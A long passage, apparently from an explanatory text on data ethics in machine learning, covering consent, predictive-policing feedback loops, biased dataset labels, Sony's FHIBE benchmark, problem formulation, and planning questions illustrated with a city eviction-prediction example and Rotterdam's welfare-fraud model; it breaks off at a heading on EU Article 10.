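In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula, refitted without race. The national transplant network, OPTN, later required it, and from January 2023 hospitals had to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost under the old formula. At Obayemi's transplant centre in Chicago, 109 of 274 eligible patients gained an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 gained none because staff couldn't find old blood tests that would prove the delay. According to a summary in Epocrates, a medical reference service,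 a national study by Khazanchi and colleagues found that more than 21,000 candidates gained time, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

Some researchers think the task force made a mistake. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the original formula led to the same treatment for Black and other patients who had the same kidney function when it was measured directly. Williams also cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who aren't Black.

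The study behind the new formula, led by Lesley Inker, gives the objection some support. The old formula overestimated Black patients' filtration rates by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' rates by 3.6 and overestimated other patients' by 3.9, so the change didn't make the estimates more accurate overall. The case for the change is that overestimates had kept Black patients from timely treatment, and that a label assigned by eye was a poor basis for medical decisions.

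A better measurement makes the choice easier. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* covers formulas that add a second blood marker, cystatin C. Their average error was −1.8 units for both Black and non-Black patients, although the plausible range for Black patients was −6.1 to 2.6. When a sensitive attribute improves a model, developers should find out what it stands in for and try to measure that instead.

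### Did people give the data for this purpose?

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, holds that people share information under the rules of a particular setting, such as a clinic or a bank, and that a new use is suspect if it breaks those rules. To check whether a new use breaks them, an analyst describes each flow of information by five features and looks for changes.

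| | Treatment at the clinic | Training the referral tool | Sale to an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose information | The patient's | The patient's | The patient's |
| What kind | Photograph of a mole | Photograph of a mole | Photograph of a mole |
| Who sends it | The patient | The clinic | The hospital |
| Who receives it | A doctor | The hospital's developers | The insurer |
| On what terms | In confidence, to treat the patient | In confidence, to help later patients | For money, to set prices |

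The photograph is the same in each column, so labelling it "private" or "public" misses most of the problem. Both new uses depart from the original one, but Nissenbaum treats a departure as a warning and then asks whether the new use serves the purposes of the setting. The referral tool may well pass this test, because it helps doctors find cancer. The sale would fail, since patients who expected their photographs to be sold might stop showing doctors their moles.

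Using people's images without their consent can be wrong even when the purpose is to reduce bias. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for about a million Flickr photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but the people pictured hadn't agreed to have their images used for face recognition. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many developers wrongly assume such licences resolve privacy concerns.

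Asking people for consent to use their data means little unless they know what they are agreeing to. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with a high rate of diabetes. Members believed the research was about diabetes, but the consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the blood.

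The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins, which concerned every member, including those who had never given blood. Individual consent can't address a harm to the whole group. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which give rights to the community as a whole. Under these principles, a community should benefit from data about it, and its own institutions should govern who uses the data. Users have to show how their work supports the community and put its members' rights and wellbeing first, including in any later use.

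CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't cover who controls the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, takes an approach consistent with CARE. It built its own speech recognition system from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and has declined to give them to outside companies.

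Strictly limiting data to the purpose they were collected for can also do harm. Patients who have died of melanoma can't consent to new research, and a dataset without them would lack some of the most important cases. People who consent may differ from people who refuse, as LinkedIn found with its survey. A community's leaders may block research that some of its members want. The hospital could reasonably reuse its old photographs for the referral tool if an independent ethics committee approved and patients could opt out. Selling the photographs to an insurer would require at least fresh consent.

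### Do the records carry an injustice forward?

Police records list the offences that officers found or heard about, so they depend partly on where officers went. Some police forces use software to predict from these records where crime will occur, then send officers there. This practice, known as predictive policing, can create a feedback loop.

Suppose the north and south of a city have equal amounts of crime, but police used to patrol the north more, so their records show 60 offences there and 40 in the south. The city has ten patrols, and each finds ten offences a week wherever it goes. If the software divides patrols in proportion to past records, six go north and find 60 offences, while four go south and find 40. The totals are now 120 and 80, so the north's share is still 60%. It will stay at 60% for as long as the city uses this method, and each week's new records will seem to confirm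 the old ones.

Now suppose the software sends all ten patrols to whichever district has more records. After one week the north has 160 records and the south has 40, so the north's share is 80%. After four weeks it is 92%. Starting with representative records wouldn't prevent this. If the city began with 51 recorded offences in the north and 49 in the south, a difference that could easily be chance, the north would have about three-quarters of the records within a week, even though every record described a real offence. HRDAG, a human-rights research group, likewise warns in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that representative crime data become unrepresentative once police act on the algorithm's predictions.

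Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model in which an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide which district to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets practically all the patrols.

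The second district's share can take a long time to reach an extreme. If both districts start with 100 records and the software keeps every record, that share would reach about 60% once police had logged 10,000 offences there, and 70% after a million. Software that flags only the worst places, or drops old records, should reach an extreme much sooner.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of the discovered offences from places that get more patrols. In the example, 60% of the patrols go north, so the city would discard 60% of the 60 new records from there and keep 24. It would discard 40% of the 40 from the south and also keep 24, so the software would receive equal figures. The method assumes that patrols find crime equally easily everywhere.

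Drug arrests in Oakland, California, show how much police records can differ from the offences people commit. Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) compared the arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The paper then ran the arrests through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. As The Markup (2021) notes, this simulation didn't use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

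Defenders of the software can point to a randomised trial analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps of 20 small areas to patrol. Whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas was decided at random each day. The ethnic mix of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

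The Los Angeles algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, most of which come from victims, so the police had less chance to generate their own evidence. The trial is reassuring about that kind of data, but it compared software with analysts and can't show whether both sent officers to the wrong places. The methods alternated from day to day, so any feedback would have entered the records used by both. Brantingham and Mohler also had a stake in the result because they co-wrote the paper that described PredPol's algorithm.

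Reports from the public also have gaps. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), but some communities are less willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true level of crime, which would leave people there with too little policing.

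Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. On average, the predictive software was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of patrolling known hotspots, though its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, so the distortion may run in different directions in different cities. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each district's pattern of reports with those of similar districts. This can flag records that need investigation, but it can't estimate how much crime is missing from them.

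The case against using drug arrests as training data is much stronger than the case against using burglary reports. The same arrests would be excellent data for studying where police go. The choice of training data still matters because almost three-quarters of British police forces used crime-prediction systems, according to a 2025 report by Amnesty International UK. Any system that decides whom to inspect, such as one that picks welfare claims for investigation, can create a similar feedback loop.

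### Do the categories insult people, or claim what nobody can see?

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, did much to start the modern boom in image recognition. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid online workers to match pictures to them. It included 2,832 categories of people, among them "loser", "kleptomaniac" and slurs. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to these categories with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied them to visitors' pictures of themselves.

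Kaiyu Yang, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, then reviewed the categories and judged 1,593 to be offensive or sensitive. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how easily each of the remaining 1,239 category names brought a picture to mind. Only 158 scored 4 or more, so fewer than 6% of the original categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture.

Checking whether a label is offensive and checking whether a photograph can show what it describes catch different faults. A slur demeans people even if every picture under it shows a member of the group it refers to. The label "philanthropist" is inoffensive, but a photograph can't show that someone gives money away. Annotators would probably choose pictures of well-dressed people, and a model trained on them would learn to associate smart clothes with generosity. Adding more annotators wouldn't help,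 because they could all agree on the same stereotype.

Crawford and Paglen raised a drawback of removing categories. When a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer study the assumptions behind it, though models trained on it may remain in use. Auditors also need some sensitive categories, such as apparent race in the study of LAION-400M's crime captions. It seems reasonable to allow these categories for checking a model but forbid using the model to predict them about strangers. Even for checking, it is better to ask people their race or gender than to guess from pictures, which Xiang and colleagues warn can entrench stereotypes and distress people who are misclassified.

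### FHIBE, an attempt to meet several criteria

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, is an attempt to build a dataset of people that meets most of these criteria. Xiang and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. Participants signed consent forms that explained the intended uses, and their median pay was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. They reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns. Sony's staff removed bystanders and details such as car number plates from the images.

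*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) allows users to test models on the images but not to train on them, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. They may not try to identify anyone, infer a person's race or religion, or use the images to evaluate emotion recognition or tools for law enforcement.

The detailed records helped the researchers explain gaps in performance. Three models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", apparently because their hairstyles varied more. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. CLIP, an older but widely used model that matches images with text, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and only 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2, which answers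 questions about pictures, sometimes gave people's occupation as "thief" or "prostitute", and these answers were linked to ancestry and pronouns.

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, but kept only 10,318 after checking quality, consent and signs of fraud. Checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total comes to about $74 per image kept, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Even at $10.75 an image, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost over $4 billion. Consent of this standard is affordable for a test set, but nobody could currently collect web-scale training data this way.

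FHIBE also has gaps. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and older people are under-represented. Its 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone have a median of nine images, far too few to estimate an error rate. The rules about who could take part also made the dataset somewhat less diverse. Participants had to pass an English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Illinois.

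Paying people well may have attracted impostors. The researchers removed 3,848 images from 1,718 people because they suspected the sender wasn't the person in the picture. Vendors had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the removed images were more likely to show them. The researchers then checked a random 400 of the people who remained and found pictures of 14 of them online. Some of the 14 may have submitted photographs they had also posted.

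People can withdraw from FHIBE and keep their pay. Sony then deletes their images, tries to replace them, and tells every user to delete the old version. It can't undo anything that a user has already built or published, and participants had to accept this when they signed.

### Should data mirror the world or correct it?

In 2015 Matthew Kay and colleagues found that women made up 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives at the time. Raising the 11% to 27% would make the results match the world, but someone who wants data to reflect a fairer world might raise it to 50%.

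One argument for using data that mirror the world as it is is that anyone can check a figure such as 27%, whereas people disagree about the ideal. Many uses also depend on true rates. A hospital that trained its model as if melanoma were equally common in all groups would misjudge patients' risks. Corrections that ignore context can also produce falsehoods. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially varied pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and the company suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people.

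Supporters of correction reply that reproducing today's proportions can also influence people. Kay's team found that people's estimates of the share of women in an occupation moved slightly towards the share in the pictures they had just seen. An image generator that always draws chief executives as men may help keep the job mostly male. On this view, developers who reproduce today's proportions are also making a choice.

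Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify what the data should represent. The bank's loan officers, for example, favoured group A although group B was equally likely to repay. Replacing the officers' decisions with repayment records would make the data both fairer and more accurate, without anyone having to imagine an ideal world.

A conflict remains if group B repays less often because employers have long underpaid its members. An accurate model would refuse them more often and prolong the effects of the underpayment. Approving both groups at the same rate would lead to more defaults, which would hurt some of the borrowers it was meant to help. The bank could offer smaller loans or longer terms, or accept some losses, but these are decisions about lending rather than data. The bank would do better to keep the repayment records accurate and apply any correction openly as a separate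 step, so that others can see its size and argue about it.

Whether pictures should be balanced or match the record can depend on the request. A balanced set of pictures is hardly misleading when someone asks for "a chief executive", since that names no particular person. But if someone asks for "the chief executives of Germany's largest companies in 1990", the pictures should match the record because the request is about a fact.

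### When the criteria conflict

People who are missing from a dataset get worse service, but adding them can expose them to harm. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to supply face recognition to Zimbabwe's government. News reports said the deal would also give the company Zimbabwean faces to train on. Such data could reduce face recognition errors for dark-skinned people everywhere. They could also help an authoritarian government track its critics, who may be safer if the cameras recognise them badly.

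Xiang and colleagues raise a related worry about "hypervisibility", the heavy exposure that some marginalised groups already face. They suggest looking for the cause of an error before collecting more people's faces. If varied hairstyles explain why face verification works less well for women, developers can make the model less sensitive to hair.

Requiring consent can make it harder to build a representative dataset, as it did for FHIBE, and protecting participants' privacy can limit what others can test with the data. Sony asked FHIBE's participants about disability and pregnancy but published only totals, so outside developers can't use the dataset to test whether a model works poorly for disabled people. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), project lead Alice Xiang describes the work as "balancing competing priorities".

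The intended use can rule a dataset out, so not every conflict calls for a balance. If a government wants to identify protesters, better coverage of a minority makes the system more dangerous to that minority, even if the people in the data consent and are well paid. The hospital, by contrast, needs about 1,700 more photographs of dark skin, and the patients who supply them belong to the group that would benefit. It can ask patients for their consent, pay them, use the photographs only for diagnosis, and refuse to share the images with insurers or the police. Patients should have a say in what the hospital promises, and it should make those promises before it takes any photographs.

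## What can be settled before the system is specified?

The hospital could make promises before taking any photographs because it already knew what the tool was for. In many projects, though, a company or a city starts with years of records and looks for something to predict with them. Judging the data then looks circular, because data are good or bad only for a particular use, and they will seem suitable for a use that was chosen to fit them.

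People can describe most of a goal without mentioning data. A housing officer knows what it means for a family to lose its home, whatever the city's database contains. If the officer writes that down before anyone consults the records, the city can see how far the records fall short of it. Otherwise, the city will probably define the goal as whatever the records measure and never notice the difference.

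### How a goal becomes a variable

A model can predict only something that a dataset records, so an employer who wants "good" salespeople has to choose a recorded substitute, such as next year's sales figures. Researchers call this step problem formulation. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains why this choice strongly affects fairness. The chosen variable may differ more between groups than another that would serve the employer just as well. It may be less accurate for one group, as arrests are when used to measure crime. Or the available data may predict it better for some groups than for others.

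One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company and watched its staff formulate a problem. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads, and they first agreed that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would lend to. Predicting that required the dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team then switched to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500, because market research suggested dealers were much more likely to finance people above that score. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. The models could barely separate people near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

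The two versions would have treated people differently. Matching people to dealers gives nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but copies whatever prejudices the dealers have. The credit-score version drops everyone below 500, including people some dealer might have accepted, though it could also introduce dealers to customers unlike their previous ones. Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the project discussed which version was fairer, and that the team chose mainly on cost and available data. They don't say which is fairer themselves. They studied only one company, but saw much the same in its other projects.

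Some problem formulations are objectionable whatever the data. Many American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's calculation that a college can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four each pay $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. A model could make these predictions equally well for every group and still move financial aid from poor students to rich ones.

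*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing several possible prediction targets for bias before choosing one. Obermeyer's group compared costs and illnesses as targets, but only after hospitals had spent years using the version that predicted costs. The comparison needs data on every possible target, which CarCorp didn't have.

### What has to wait

The table separates what an organisation can settle in advance from facts about the system that exist only once there is a model to test.

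| Subject | Can be settled early | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Who the people are, and where and when the system will be used on them | Whether the people who turn up match that description |
| Construct | What the system should find out, and which stand-ins are too poor to use | How closely the model's scores follow it |
| Sources | Which records nobody may use | How well the permitted records predict |
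| Small groups | How many cases a fair test of each group needs | The error rate in each group |
| Known gaps | Whom the existing records leave out | How much worse the model does for them |
| Shortcuts | Which recorded attributes go with the label | Which of them the model has learned to use |
| Action | How many people the organisation can help, and what a mistake costs them | The score at which to act |

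An organisation can also set early limits on things it can measure only later. It might decide not to use any model that misses more than 30% of cases in any group. It is best to fix the limit before training starts, because people who have spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever it achieves. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) note in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that teams that have invested in an idea may be reluctant to explore others.

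### Documents and lists of questions

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020), from a group at Google, provides the most detailed tool for planning data. It borrows from software engineering and proposes five documents for every dataset: a requirements specification, a design, a diary of how people built it, a test report and a maintenance plan. The requirements specification comes first and names an owner. Its template covers intended and unintended uses, the people consulted, and how the team resolved their conflicts. It also covers where the data should come from, who should be represented and in what numbers, who should label the data, and how long to keep them.

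A good requirement is specific enough that the finished dataset could fail it. "The photographs should be diverse" is too vague to test. "At least 250 confirmed cancers on dark skin, photographed by family doctors on their phones" is better, because no number of clinic photographs would meet it. Hutchinson and colleagues separate requirements, which state what the data must be and why, from design, which covers how to get them. They warn that developers like to start collecting data before the requirements are finished, and that people may write requirements to fit an existing dataset. One safeguard would be to have someone who hasn't seen the dataset write the requirements. The EU's AI Act will require some planning of this kind for high-risk systems.

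The better-known document is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 by analogy with the sheets that come with electronic components. In it, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Creators can read the questions before they start, but because a datasheet describes a finished dataset, they write most of the answers after making the important choices. The datasheet for FHIBE, for example, helps a developer decide whether to use Sony's images but can't change who is in them.

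Neither document is much help in deciding whether to build a system at all. Kawakami and colleagues worked with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups to design their guidebook for that decision. Of its 132 questions, 52 concern goals and intended use, 38 society and law, 24 the system's operation, and only 18 data and modelling. In one of the best, staff imagine that the tool does its job perfectly, then say what new problems this would cause elsewhere.

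An agency would appoint a facilitator, who picks a topic, invites the right people and runs a workshop on a shortlist of questions. The facilitator writes up the group's recommendation, its reasons, the tasks still to do and the main counter-arguments, and the agency publishes the report for comment. The researchers had planned to require consensus, but participants told them this was impractical. A weakness of the process is that no answer obliges the agency to stop. The agencies were still planning pilots when the guidebook came out, so its effect on real decisions was unknown.

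In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) criticise ordinary ethics checklists because a list of steps to complete before release assumes that there will be a release. They call this attitude "deploy by default". They sketch questions about whether a model is appropriate in the first place, based on the kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

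The most useful of these questions is what the organisation would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. Staff at a child-protection hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm within a year if nobody investigates. They would then list the outcomes in their data that could stand in for the oracle's answer. One is a second call to the hotline, which the agency knows about for every child, but poor families and families of colour are reported more often at the same level of risk. Another is removal from home, which the agency observes only for the families it investigates. Comparing these outcomes with the oracle's answer shows for whom they differ. Coston and colleagues offer this as a sketch for others to develop, and say that good answers would not be enough to justify a system.

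### When prediction is the wrong tool

A stronger argument is that there should be a presumption against a whole class of systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2022), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They find seven recurring faults. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target is rarely what people care about, and the training data rarely match the place of use. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Errors fall unevenly on different groups, a proper right of appeal uses up the promised savings, and people change their behaviour to get a better score. They want the burden to be on developers, not critics, to show whether a system has these faults.

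The first fault would remain even with perfect data. Knowing who will be evicted doesn't tell a city which evictions a grant would prevent. Some tenants owe far more than any grant would cover, and others need only a letter from a lawyer. The city wants to know how much difference its help would make, which is usually harder than predicting who will be evicted.

People also make predictions, often badly. A city with 400 grants and 1,000 families in trouble has to choose among them somehow, and a tired official with a stack of forms may be less fair than a model. The harm from an error also depends on what the system does. Kawakami and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that it wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. An unnecessary phone call offering help with the rent does much less damage.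 The argument against predictive systems is therefore a better reason to make developers justify them than to ban them.

### A city that wants to help tenants

Suppose 40,000 households in a city rent their homes, and about 1,000 of them are forced out each year. The city can afford to help 400. A software firm offers to predict which tenants need help, using court records of eviction cases, the city's rent accounts and its benefit files. The city could ask these questions about the proposal, in this order.

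| Question | Stop if |
|---|---|
| What will the city do with a prediction? | It has no help to offer, or would pass the scores to landlords |
| Would something simpler do? | A simple rule or a phone line would reach the same people in time |
| What would the city ask an oracle? | Staff can't agree on the question |
| How close do the records come to the answer? | They miss far more of one group's cases, and no better record exists |
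| Has past help changed the records? | Nobody recorded who got help |
| Which records are off limits? | Nothing relevant is left without them |
| Can the city test the smallest groups? | It can't, and would still rely on the scores for them |
| What do tenants think? | They would avoid the city's services for fear of a score |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains similar interview questions for the leaders of a homelessness project, including which alternatives to AI they considered and whom they consulted.

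The tenants' proposal passes the first three rows. The city would offer grants and legal advice. Courts could tell the city about every new eviction case, but by then it is often too late to help. Staff agree that they would ask the oracle which families will lose their homes this year unless the city helps them.

It fails at the fourth because only 600 of the 1,000 losses go through a court. Many tenants leave when a landlord threatens them. Suppose recent migrants account for 200 of the losses but only 50 of the court cases. A model that correctly predicted every court case would find 25% of the migrant families who lose their homes and 69% of the others. The firm can't fix this with a better algorithm or more court records.

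The city can start again with a proposal that covers only its own tenants, because it owns 12,000 of the homes and can ask every family that moves out why it left. This time the fifth question causes the difficulty. Suppose 100 households have large debts, and half of them would lose their homes without help. Staff helped 60 of the 100, which cut the risk for those 60 to 10%. The records then show 26 losses, 6 among the households that were helped and 20 among the other 40. Another 100 households have smaller debts, a risk of 35% and no help, so the records show 35 losses. A model trained on these records will rank the second group as higher risk than the first and direct help away from the families who need it most.

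Coston and colleagues point out that statisticians can reliably estimate what would have happened without help only if they know who got help and everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. If caseworkers chose families by instinct and kept no notes, the city should stop here.

If the city gets past that, it might rule out medical notes and records of stays in women's shelters and still have rent payments to work with. Some groups may be too small, though. By the formula the hospital used, if a model catches around 80% of the home losses in a group, the city needs about 246 losses to measure that share to within five percentage points. If 30 disabled tenants lose city-owned homes each year, collecting that many takes about eight years. The city could accept a rougher estimate or leave decisions about disabled tenants to its staff.

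Few publicly known projects have stopped this early. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, identified 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Developers or users had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. The database relies on public reports, mostly about systems already in use, so it can't show how many ideas organisations drop privately. To learn about some of these, they also surveyed practitioners. Overall, they found that organisations often abandon systems for reasons unrelated to ethics, including cost, missing data, legal risk and managers' loss of interest. Someone who thinks the tenants' model is unfair may therefore have a better chance of stopping it by pointing out that the city has no usable label.

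### Would reading Rotterdam's list have been enough?

From 2018 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model from the consulting firm Accenture to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. The model learned from past fraud cases and used 315 variables. The city investigated roughly the 10% of recipients with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and tested it on anonymised data about residents. Mothers from non-Dutch backgrounds who were struggling financially received some of the highest risk scores, especially if they were young and spoke little Dutch.

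Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have seen this coming. Anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare, with its suspicion of single mothers and migrants, could have read the list of variables and recognised the target. They picked out 14 variables from a letter that a city official published in 2021. These are some of them, with importance measured relative to age:

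| Variable | Importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city required the person to learn Dutch | 15.2 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.8 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age at first birth | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |

The list of variables is enough to raise several objections without any testing. Most describe people's circumstances rather than their actions. A medical exemption, for example, is a legitimate reason for not looking for work. Van Schie and colleagues also note that the list left out how much benefit people received and whether they were entitled to it, which is odd for a model of benefit fraud. And past fraud cases depend on whom inspectors chose to investigate, the same selective labelling that distorts loan and biopsy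 records.

But the list doesn't show that young migrant mothers would get high scores. The importance figures measure how much a variable affected the scores, not whether it raised or lowered them. The figure for number of children would look the same if large families had scored lower. The figures also come from the trained model, so a reader in 2017 would have had 315 unranked variable names. Van Schie and colleagues chose their 14 variables after the journalists had published their findings.

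So the claim relies partly on hindsight. Their comparison with seven other Dutch government systems doesn't fix this, because they selected those systems for being discriminatory, so it can't show how often similar variables cause no harm. A fair test would give readers the variable lists of a dozen unnamed systems, some later found to be biased and some not, and have them write down which groups each system would disadvantage.

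In one of the seven, officials did act on a category early. The Dutch police tested a crime-prediction system that used the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background, and removed that variable before the national launch in 2017. Van Schie and colleagues object that the system still learns from past police reports. Rotterdam's 2021 repair was similarly limited because it removed sex but kept the number of children and the mother's age at first birth, which could still help a model identify mothers.

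Still, Rotterdam had reason enough to stop before training, even without foreseeing which group would suffer, because the labels were unsuitable and there was no information about entitlement. The model's poor accuracy wasn't visible at that stage, but the journalists reported that, according to the city's internal documents, the model was little better than picking people at random.

### Who should be in the room?

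The practical reason to involve caseworkers and the people a system affects is that they know things the data may not show. A welfare recipient could have told Rotterdam why people miss appointments. Tenants know which landlords evict by threat, and caseworkers know which boxes on a form nobody fills in properly. In *public ai assurance*, Nesta, a British innovation charity, expects tools to be more accurate and better suited to their task if many kinds of people help to develop them. There is also a democratic reason to involve the people affected, which is that they should have a say in a result they have to live with, even if they have nothing to add about the data.

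The evidence that involvement improves systems is thin and comes mostly from interviews. Developers told Kawakami and colleagues that they wished they had talked earlier about what their tools were for. One agency leader recalled believing that "the community" was guiding the agency's work, then realising that the people giving guidance weren't necessarily those affected by its decisions. Chappidi and Singh list feedback from affected people as one of six kinds of reason for dropping a system, but note that its influence is hard to trace because people seldom write publicly about systems that are never released. Several cities could produce better evidence together by choosing at random which proposals go to a panel of residents, then having reviewers who don't know which were chosen count the remaining faults.

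Critics say that much participation is for show. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) calls this habit "Add Diverse Stakeholders and Stir" in its subtitle. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed informing and consulting people as "tokenism" if officials keep all the power to decide. Community advocates told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies invite people in and never follow up, or ask for comments once the tool exists. Amsterdam piloted its own welfare-fraud model even though a council of benefit recipients objected.

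The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives public employees arguments for persuading their bosses to consult residents. Some are about democratic principle, some about saving time and money, and some about public relations. The public relations arguments may well persuade a reluctant manager, but an agency can improve its image by holding a meeting that changes nothing.

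The best test of whether participation is real is what the participants can change. In the tenants' case, the city could let a panel of renters stop the project over how it uses the scores, which records it uses, or whether people would stay away. It could leave the group-size calculation to statisticians, as long as they explain the result. The advocates also wanted payment, more than one way to take part, and a report on what happened afterwards. Panels take time, and a few renters can't speak for 40,000 households, so the city would still need to look for groups that nobody on the panel belongs to.

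Employees need some protection too. One caseworker told Kawakami and colleagues that attendance should be compulsory, because volunteers would be self-selected. The caseworker also said that social workers might prefer to meet on their own first and send managers a written list of concerns. Existing tools help more with discussions inside an organisation than outside it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) recommends that AI ethics toolkits do more to support work with people who have no technical background, and the first version of the Situate guidebook is for agency staff only.

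### Models with no single use

The tenants' sequence doesn't work for the web pages used to train a large language model. Such a model has no single use, so the sequence fails at the first row and there is no oracle question to ask.

A developer can make some decisions before knowing how the system will be used. It can exclude sources that are unacceptable for any purpose, such as images of child abuse. It can choose which languages the model will support, set a minimum amount of text for each, and keep a sample of everything its filters remove. It can also list uses the data aren't meant for, as the template from Hutchinson and colleagues does, though such a list has little effect unless the developer enforces it through its terms of use.

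Developers can settle more in advance for later stages of training. Before collecting people's ratings of the model's answers, they can specify who the raters should be and how many they need, much as the hospital specified its photographs.

When somebody adapts the model to a task, it has a specific use again, so nearly all the questions apply. Suppose the city drops its prediction project and instead wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about eviction. It can list the languages its tenants speak, collect real questions from its phone line, have housing lawyers write the answers, and work out how many questions it needs in each language for a fair test. It can't inspect or repair the web text the model was trained on. A few hundred extra examples may not fix a model that gives bad legal advice in Somali, so the city should decide beforehand that Somali speakers will get a person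 on the phone if that happens.

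## What do laws and standards require of training data?

Most organisations are not yet required to plan their data as carefully as the city did with its tenants or the hospital with its photographs. From December 2027, EU law will require much of that planning for high-risk AI systems. American law mostly concerns how a system treats people, and training data becomes relevant only when someone asks what caused the result.

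### What Article 10 asks for

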